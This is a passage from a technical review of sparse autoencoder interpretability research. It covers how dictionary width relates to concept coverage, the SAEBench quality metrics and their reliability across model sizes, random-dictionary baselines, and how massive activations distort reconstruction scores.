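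The two teams also chose their training lengths differently. Templeton and colleagues fixed a compute budget for the 34M dictionary and picked the number of training steps that would minimise the loss. Earlier tests had suggested that the number of features should grow slightly faster than the number of steps as the budget grows. Gao and colleagues object to optimising for compute because the goal of training is good features, which a low error doesn't guarantee. A wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily because it has more features to choose from.

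### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Even the 34M dictionary missed things that Claude 3 Sonnet could recall. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt that named it and took the five features that responded most strongly on its last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations singled out that concept. The researchers compared the results with how often the concept's name occurs in text similar to the SAE's training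 data.

Only common concepts had features, and the frequency threshold was similar in all four categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of working features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped.

The rule gives a threshold roughly 490 times lower for Anthropic's largest Claude dictionary than for a typical GPT-2 dictionary. Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features, with none dead from layer 6 on, so the threshold for those layers would be about 1 in 24,576 tokens, or 41 per million. Anthropic's 34M dictionary has 12 million working features, which gives a threshold of about 0.083 per million. A concept that appears 100 times per million tokens should therefore have a feature in both,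 while one that appears once per million should have a feature only in Anthropic's. A concept that appears once per billion tokens is too rare for either and would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

Applying the rule to GPT-2 is an extrapolation, since Templeton and colleagues tested it on only one model, using dictionaries with at least a million working features. If the rule holds for GPT-2, a rare concept's absence from a 25K dictionary is almost no evidence that the model lacks it. The rule would also give a 16K dictionary for Gemma 2 9B a threshold of 61 per million, so the larger model would appear to have fewer rare concepts than GPT-2 small.

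A simple model explains why the threshold should fall in this way. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume that each concept is either present or absent and occurs on a fraction p of tokens. Whenever the concept appears, the SAE's loss is 1 if it has no feature for it and a small sparsity penalty λ if it does. The feature therefore reduces the average loss per token by p(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of N features covers the N most common concepts. If the frequency of the Nth most common concept is roughly proportional to 1/N, as in Zipf's law for words, then so is the threshold. Templeton and colleagues mention the same law as a possible explanation.

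An SAE can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can specify it together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. They also couldn't tell from their experiment whether a feature was missing because of the SAE or the language model. They trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training text, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other.

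### New features and finer versions of old ones

Many of the extra features in a wider dictionary come from feature splitting and don't cover new concepts. Claude's 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, while the 4M dictionary has two and the 34M dictionary has eleven narrower ones. But the two wider dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features nearby that match nothing in the 1M dictionary.

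Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, devised a way to separate the two effects. They compared the feature directions in the GPT-2 small dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a feature in the wider dictionary novel if its similarity to every feature in the narrower one was at most 0.7. For example, both dictionaries have a feature for the word "with", and the similarity between these two features is 0.99. The wider dictionary also has a feature for "make sure", whose closest match in the narrower one, a feature for words such as "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of 0.35.

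They then added the wider dictionary's features to the narrower one, one at a time. Of the 657 novel features, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, because the narrower dictionary already covered the same content and the reconstruction then included it twice. Adding all the novel features together cut the error by almost 10 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for switching to the wider dictionary. The 0.7 cut-off, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary, does not cleanly separate features that reduce the error from those that increase it, since 281 of the features with a close match also reduced it.

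Features in a wider dictionary that closely match those in a narrower one mainly make the description sparser. When Bussmann and Leask replaced features in the narrower dictionary with their finer counterparts, L0 (the average number of features active per token) fell. They also built a dictionary of 40,214 features by collecting only novel features from dictionaries of increasing width and retraining the decoder. It reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304 features, but its L0 was much higher. An earlier version with 10,485 features already had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width.

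Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two dictionaries on Pythia-410M, with 8,192 and 16,384 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the paper that grew out of this work, extends the method to Gemma 2 2B, but with a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the proportions of novel features in GPT-2 and Gemma aren't comparable. The experiments suggest that widening the dictionary has both effects in all three models, but they give no evidence that the balance between those effects changes with model size.

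The same paper describes another way a dictionary can grow without finding new concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them when the dictionary has room for them.

To look for such combinations, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions,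 so they miss some of what many features contain.

### Width spent on curved structures

Michaud and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that training keeps adding features for a common concept while rarer concepts get none. This could happen if the common concept corresponds to a curve or surface in activation space, known as a manifold, instead of a single direction. The weekdays in GPT-2 seem to be an example of such a manifold, since the activations that SAE features reconstruct for their names form a circle. An SAE could describe any point on a circle with a few features along its axes. But it could also place many features around the circle, each active on a short arc, with each one lowering the loss a little further.

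In one model of dictionary scaling, the frequency of the ith most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a manifold with n features falls as n^(−β). The number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary's width N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were simple directions, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

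Michaud and colleagues' experiments with artificial manifolds gave mixed results. SAEs trained on points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions kept improving slowly up to at least 10,000 features, with β around 0.05. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the improvement stopped at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this second case more realistic, because features in language models vary in strength, and they call it probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

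Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in Gemma Scope. If many features crowd onto one manifold, they should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, but few features in the layer 12 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary where they examined these features, which had 262,000 features in total, the neighbours were all dead, so the pairs were not dividing up a manifold.

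Estimating α from real features proved harder. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, firing frequency fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7 on that basis. But their model defines the exponent as 1 + α, so the measured exponents would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. They leave open whether real SAEs suffer from the problem. Severe crowding looks unlikely in Gemma, but the evidence covers one small model and would miss features spread more loosely over a manifold.

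The number of active features, k, may matter as much as the dictionary's width. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known manifolds and a fixed dictionary of 512 features. When k was too low, unrelated groups of features split each manifold between them. A small set of features covered each manifold best at around k = 4, and at higher values many redundant features fired on the same point.

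## Quality scores across model sizes

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features correspond to recognisable concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *SAEBench* by scoring SAEs on eight metrics, six of which use concepts chosen in advance. They trained the same series of SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, so their results are evidence about whether feature quality changes with model size.

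### What the metrics measure

Sparse probing uses short texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. SAEBench has 35 of these classification tasks, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. It averages each feature's value over the tokens in each text. It then picks the k features whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts and trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. A high score at k = 1 means single features track the concepts well.

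The absorption metric uses spelling because a token's first letter is always known. For example, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe on the language model's activations to recognise tokens that start with S, and treat the probe's direction p as the model's direction for that property. They then find the SAE feature that best detects the same tokens. This feature starts the main set, and they add another only if it raises the detection score by more than 0.03. The metric therefore does not penalise an SAE that splits the letter into a few clear cases.

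Next, they check each test token that the probe classifies correctly. A feature with value a and direction d contributes a(d · p) to the S direction. If the main features contribute less than the activation itself contains, and other features make up some of the difference, the token's absorption score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{\text{main}} a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}$$

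Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 5 along p. The main S feature contributes 1, and a separate feature for the word "short" contributes 3. This token's score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the main feature had contributed 5, the score would be zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens, so 95 tokens at zero and five at 0.75 give 0.0375. SAEBench reports one minus this number, 0.9625, so that higher is better.

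Three metrics test whether one can remove a concept through its features. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it picks up gender as well as profession. SAEBench ablates the features most related to gender (20 in the main results) and tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is the gain in accuracy as a fraction of the original gap to a classifier trained directly on profession. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.69 and the directly trained classifier reaches 0.90, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3.

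Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. It ablates the features most related to one class, such as dentists, and measures how much more accuracy falls for that class than for the others on average. A high score means separate features represent the classes. The third removal metric, unlearning, sets biology features to negative values whenever they fire. A dictionary scores well if the language model then gets worse at questions about dangerous biology but keeps at least 99 per cent of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

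RAVEL measures disentanglement by editing facts while the model runs. For example, it copies selected feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages the success rates for changing the first fact and preserving the second.

For automated explanation, GPT-4o mini describes a feature and then uses the description to predict whether the feature fires in each of 14 other passages. Four of the passages come from text where the feature fires, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 features. If the feature fires in none of the random passages, a judge that always answers "no" will score 10/14, or 71 per cent, so a score of 85 per cent is only 14 points above that baseline. The eighth metric is loss recovered.

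### Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated (which separates whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires) and P-annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty during training). They trained each kind at three widths (4K, 16K and 64K) and six target sparsities, from an L0 of 20 to 640. They used the same 500 million tokens of The Pile, in the same order, for every SAE.

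The design matches the SAE recipes well across the two language models but leaves other differences. The SAEs are relatively deeper in Pythia, at layer 8 of 12, than in Gemma, at layer 12 of 26. At equal width, the Pythia SAEs also have three times as many features per residual dimension. The text used to train the SAEs matches Pythia's training data but not Gemma's.

On Gemma, the ranking of SAE recipes depends on the metric. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructs best, followed by TopK, with Matryoshka in the lower half and ReLU last. But between an L0 of 40 and 200, the 64K Matryoshka dictionaries lead on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Wider dictionaries score better on loss recovered and automated explanation, but absorption and SCR worsen with width for most recipes, probably because of feature splitting, though Matryoshka largely avoids this.

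The reconstruction trends are the same on Pythia-160M. The four metrics that rely on labelled concepts and run on both models (sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP) show substantially different patterns. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappears. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Pythia represents professions, demographics and spelling more weakly, which would leave less for the metrics to measure. This is plausible, but the difference in depth could also contribute. Relative dictionary size is a less likely cause. If Matryoshka helps by preventing excessive splitting, it should help more on Pythia, where a dictionary of the same width is larger relative to the model.

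Quality scores follow much more similar trends across the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both models, widening the dictionary from 16K to 1M improves loss recovered and automated explanation scores but worsens absorption, SCR and TPP scores. Sparse probing scores rise in later layers of both models. All of these dictionaries use JumpReLU, so they can't show whether different recipes also rank the same at both sizes.

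Dead features can make an SAE look better than it is on absorption. In an earlier web version of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer kinds. After the researchers improved the training of the ReLU SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption of all. The earlier result probably came from a high share of dead features. The researchers also found that absorption increases with training time, so a briefly trained GPT-2 dictionary could score better on this metric than a Gemma Scope dictionary without having cleaner features.

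### Why raw scores don't compare

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench metrics on public dictionaries for three model families. The table gives averages over five runs. "Large probing set" is a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks, and the number after SCR or TPP is how many features the test ablates.

| Metric | GPT-2 small, 32K | Gemma 2 2B, 16K | Gemma 2 2B, 64K | Llama 3.1 8B, 32K |
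|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large probing set, k = 1 | 0.690 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |
| Large probing set, k = 5 | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Automated explanation | 0.868 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.128 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.121 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.337 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.127 |

Which model has the best features depends on the metric. GPT-2 small is last on all three probing measures but has the highest explanation score. Llama, the largest model, is last on SCR and TPP. On Gemma, moving from 16K to 64K features lowers SCR by 0.113, more than twice the gap between GPT-2 small and the 64K Gemma dictionary. The SCR gap between GPT-2 small and Gemma therefore depends heavily on which Gemma dictionary is used.

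Probing scores depend on the language model as well as the SAE. If GPT-2 small hardly represents a profession in its activations, even a perfect SAE can't supply a feature that detects it. Absorption scores come from a spelling test that uses tokens from each model's own vocabulary, so Gemma and Pythia are tested on different tokens, and each score counts only the tokens on which that model's probe succeeds. RAVEL uses facts that the model already completes correctly, and Chanin notes that SAEBench's version has data only for Gemma 2 2B. Variance explained isn't comparable across models either, since extremely large values in a few dimensions inflate it by different amounts in different models, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed most of their metrics to compare SAEs on the same language model.

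### Random models and random dictionaries

An SAE can also get respectable scores on a model that has learned nothing about language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random weights and found interpretable features. The activations of these models still depend on the input tokens, so a feature can always fire on one word and be easy to describe.

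Karvonen and colleagues repeated this comparison with more metrics on Pythia-1B, using 16K TopK dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens. The trained model's dictionary did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated explanation. Probing the random model's dictionary worked about as well as probing the residual stream directly, or worse. They conclude that SAEs on random models don't capture meaningful abstract features. They scored explanations differently from Heap and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups' conclusions are compatible if features get high automated explanation scores mostly for being easy to describe, whether or not the model learned anything.

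On TPP, by contrast, the random model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the random model's weaker probes. A linear probe on the full residual stream reached 94 per cent accuracy on the sparse probing tasks for the trained Pythia-1B and 84 per cent for the random one. TPP measures changes from the probes' starting accuracy, so the same problem would affect a comparison of GPT-2 with Gemma.

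Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made part of the dictionary random. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random directions that determine when features fire. A soft-frozen decoder can move its feature directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. For the two fully frozen versions, it uses the better of two ways to draw the random directions.

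| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. However, they base the match on the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on RAVEL but scores clearly lower on probing, while the frozen decoder is the closest baseline on probing but scores far lower on RAVEL. Across all their comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly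 better in 21 of 30 cases on probing at k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because the constraint leaves plenty of room to learn. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly point out that a feature direction is almost certain to lie outside the permitted range, but a partial match may be enough for many tests. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps similarity to any perpendicular direction at 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. This supports their criticism of RAVEL as a metric.

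Chanin's controls help explain the results for frozen decoders. He shuffled the feature directions of a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each feature fired in the right places but wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated explanation stayed at 0.790, because both metrics depend only on when features fire. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A frozen decoder can do well on sparse probing and automated explanation because its encoder can still learn. When Chanin also randomised the encoder and kept the L0 the same, all six metrics he tested fell, but sparse probing was still 0.744 and automated explanation 0.694. Those two scores are more realistic baselines than 0.5 or zero.

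There is no sign here that the metrics separate learned features from random ones more clearly in larger language models. On probing at k = 5, the best frozen baseline was 6 per cent behind the trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 3 per cent behind at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. One layer per model is not enough to establish a trend.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The features occurred at very different rates, as they do in real text, and about 20 were active at a time. Each of the four kinds of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. On the real Gemma activations, TopK had no such advantage over its random baselines, so the artificial test may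 favour it.

### Simple baselines

Whether SAEs beat other methods depends heavily on which methods they are compared with. Karvonen and colleagues found that single SAE features detect concepts much better than single dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, which reach an accuracy of 0.65. Gemma Scope features also have better explanation scores than MLP neurons or principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. These are weak baselines because none of them was meant to isolate a concept.

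Methods that learn from labelled examples outperform SAEs. On RAVEL, a supervised method that learns its own directions scores 0.87, compared with 0.71 for Chanin's 64K Gemma Scope dictionary. According to Chanin's summary, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. This held even with little training data, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, where one might expect SAEs to help. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety-relevant probing task.

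Results on steering are similar. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering Gemma 2 models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features did worse than asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. The features also did worse than the difference in means, a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

These results limit what one can claim for SAEs on larger models, but they don't show that the features get worse with size. Testing this would require measuring the gap between the SAE and the baseline on the same tasks in small and large models. The supervised methods also need to know the concept in advance, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody has labeled.

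### Noise in the metrics

Chanin also evaluated the 64K Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds to measure how much the scores vary when the SAE stays the same. Two single scores must differ by about 3.93s to be significantly different at the 95 per cent level, where s is the metric's standard deviation over these runs. This threshold is 0.004 for the large probing set at k = 1, 0.016 for automated explanation and 0.035 for ordinary sparse probing at k = 1. GPT-2 small's lead of 0.008 over Llama in automated explanation is therefore below the threshold, but its deficit on the large probing set is above it. For TPP with ten ablated features, the threshold is about 0.039 and the average score is only 0.025, so comparing two single scores is nearly useless.

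SCR and TPP are noisy, and they can also fail to track SAE quality. When Chanin trained new SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, both scores at 500 ablated features fell as training progressed, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. He also tested both metrics on artificial activations with known features, where he could build a perfect dictionary. With ten ablated features, SCR ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

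Chanin's results weaken the clearest evidence that SAE rankings depend on model size, which is that Matryoshka's SCR advantage on Gemma disappears on Pythia-160M. The advantage on Gemma is probably too large to be noise, but SCR may not measure what it is meant to. Matryoshka's lead on Gemma is better supported, because it also appears in RAVEL, one of the less noisy metrics, and in absorption, which Chanin didn't audit.

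Sparse probing was more reliable, and its scores on the artificial data mostly rose with the true quality of the dictionary. But it did not separate good dictionaries well, since nearly all of them exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on single features at k = 16. Small differences between recipes were also hard to detect on Gemma. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best for each seed.

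### What a valid comparison would need

A comparison of two language models needs SAEs matched in recipe, text, depth and dictionary size. It also needs several sparsity levels, and several training seeds because two runs of the same recipe learn partly different features. The absorption test should use only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The other tasks should use concepts that an ordinary probe can detect in both models.

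The scores also need a floor and a ceiling for each language model. For sparse probing, the floor could be the accuracy of a random dictionary with the same width and L0, and the ceiling that of a probe on the full activations. The comparable quantity is then

$$\frac{\text{SAE score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a small model's SAE scores 0.82, with a floor of 0.72 and a ceiling of 0.88, while a large model's scores 0.87, with a floor of 0.74 and a ceiling of 0.95. The large model's raw score is 0.05 higher, but when each score is rescaled so that its floor is 0 and its ceiling is 1, both are about 0.62. The two SAEs recover about the same share of what a probe can find, and the difference in raw scores comes from the language models. SAEBench provides most of the data needed for this correction, but its published comparison of Pythia and Gemma doesn't apply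 it.

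## Features produced by architecture

Some differences between the features of two language models come from how the models are built and have little to do with the meaning of text.

### Position features

Before GPT-2's first layer, the residual stream is simply the sum of a token's vector and the learned vector for its position:

$$x = e_{\text{token}} + p_{\text{position}}$$

An SAE trained on the sum of GPT-2's token and position embeddings has to reconstruct both, so it learns features for position as well as for tokens. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) studies the position features in an SAE that Bloom trained on GPT-2 small. According to Neuronpedia, Bloom's released SAE for these embeddings was trained on sequences of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, so this SAE was not trained on the last 896 and may reconstruct later positions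 badly.

Pythia, Gemma and Llama use rotary position encoding, which is applied only inside attention. The dot product of one token's query vector with another's key vector determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Rotary encoding rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, so the dot product depends on the distance between the tokens instead of their absolute positions. The residual stream before Pythia-160M's first layer therefore contains no information about position, and no SAE could find position features there. The position encoding explains this difference from GPT-2 small, not model size or training text.

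The difference is much smaller in later layers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from activations halfway through each model. On texts of up to 128 tokens, the regression explained 99 per cent of the variance in GPT-2, 92 per cent in Pythia-160M and 93 to 97 per cent in larger rotary models. The rotary models have to compute position, and one available signal is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself.

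*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports position features of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the distance from the start of the text and occur at all depths. Others track the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph and are prominent only before layer 10. The paragraph features did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, which suggests that they follow real paragraph boundaries. Position features in later layers can therefore reflect the structure of a text, unlike those before GPT-2's first layer, which only describe an input that GPT-2 receives directly.

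### How massive activations create attention sinks

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few dimensions of the residual stream. *House of Cards* (2024) describes how it affects only a few tokens, either at the start of the text or at delimiters such as full stops, depending on the model. The same tokens usually become attention sinks, meaning that later tokens attend to them strongly regardless of their meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama and Qwen models.

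The process starts in an early MLP. In Llama 2 7B, each affected output of this MLP is approximately λ(s · h)², where h is the token's normalised activation, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Doubling h's component along s therefore quadruples the output. The affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they become large together, in fixed proportions.

This formula relies on a type of MLP that GPT-2 and Pythia don't have, so the details must differ in those models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation of massive activations holds for only a few models. According to the paper, massive activations appear once a single dimension of the MLP's input passes a threshold.

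The residual stream then carries the large values forward. Later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the values persist until a layer near the end cancels them. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP in layer 7 creates them and the MLPs in the last two of the 36 layers remove them.

Before each attention step, normalisation makes the affected token's vector almost the same in every text. Suppose one of 4,096 dimensions has a value of 1,000 and the others have values around 1. RMSNorm reduces the large value to about 64 and the others to about 0.06, so nearly everything specific to the text disappears. The token's key is then almost constant, and the model can learn queries that match it.

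*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that match scores are slightly positive for tokens with massive activations and tend to be negative for other tokens. Attention exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If the first token has massive activations and scores 1, and 50 other tokens score −4 each, the first token gets 75 per cent of the attention.

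*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token's value vector, which other tokens receive when they attend to it, is unusually small. An attention head can therefore direct most of its attention to that token and add little to the residual stream.

### Why SAE recipes drop or rescale these tokens

Massive activations cause trouble for SAEs because training minimises squared error. A 1 per cent error on a value of 1,000 adds 100 to the squared error, as much as missing a hundred values of 1 completely. Most public releases therefore treat the affected tokens specially. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale every activation to the same length, and Qwen-Scope drops activations above an undisclosed length.

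Dropping the first token stops one direction from dominating the variance in activations in some models but not others. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. Leaving out the first token lowers PC1's share from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The share only falls from 92 to 88 per cent in Pythia-160M and stays above 99 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, because other tokens in these models have massive activations too.

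A dictionary can look useless when it is evaluated on tokens that were excluded from its training. Delisle and Tan tested a Qwen-Scope dictionary for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. On all tokens, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 1.02, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. After they removed the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the largest activations, the FVU was 0.24.

The length of the test passages also affects FVU, because the first token makes up a larger share of a short passage. For one released Pythia-160M dictionary, FVU was 0.024 on 128-token passages and 0.119 on 2,049-token passages, although reconstruction outside PC1 was slightly better on the longer ones.

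### The error that a good score can hide

To see how PC1 distorts the FVU, split each activation into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The squared errors of the two parts add up. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where "content" means everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

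$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

For GPT-2, w₁ is 0.970. An SAE that explains 99.6 per cent of the variance has a total FVU of 0.004, so its content FVU, the fraction of variance outside PC1 that it fails to explain, is about 0.004 / 0.030 = 0.13, or 13 per cent. Unrounded figures from held-out text give 14.1 per cent.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs halfway through the layers of ten language models, with four features per residual dimension and 64 active features per token. The table gives results for eight of these models. The last two columns show how many of the 50 most important features recur when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, first for ordinary SAEs and then for SAEs trained without PC1.

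| Language model | PC1 share, w₁ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur, without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.970 | 0.4% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.934 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.964 | 0.9% | 22.7% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.957 | 1.3% | 28.4% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.781 | 4.7% | 20.8% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.700 | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92% | 94.5% |
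| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.969 | 0.8% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% | 99.5% |

The Qwen dictionary has the worst content FVU of the eight, although its total FVU makes it look 180 times as accurate as the one for Gemma 2 9B. Within the Pythia family, content FVU rises steadily with model size, a trend that is not visible in total FVU. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models are harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of active features. However, all the SAEs had the same training budget, so the wider dictionaries for larger models had less data per feature, which may explain part of the rise.

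PC1's share depends much more on the model family than on size. GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same share, although Llama has about 65 times as many parameters. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the share ranges from 0.700 in Gemma to 0.999 in Qwen. Size may still matter in very small models, since Pythia-70M has a share of only 0.82 on held-out text.

Gemma's lower share could come from its extra normalisation after each sublayer, though the comparison of families doesn't test this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations. The share also depends on whether each text starts with the special token. Without it, PC1's share in Gemma 2 2B is only about 9 per cent.

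Massive activations come from training as well as architecture. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 5 per cent of the variance before the first layer and 93 per cent a few layers later, while in versions with random weights it stays at around 4 to 5 per cent at every layer. PC1's share can fall again near the end of a model, and in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B it is 11 per cent. The choice of layer can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

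### Why the most important features are unstable

Delisle and Tan define a feature's importance as how much ablating it worsens the model's predictions. They count a feature as recurring if another run has a feature whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

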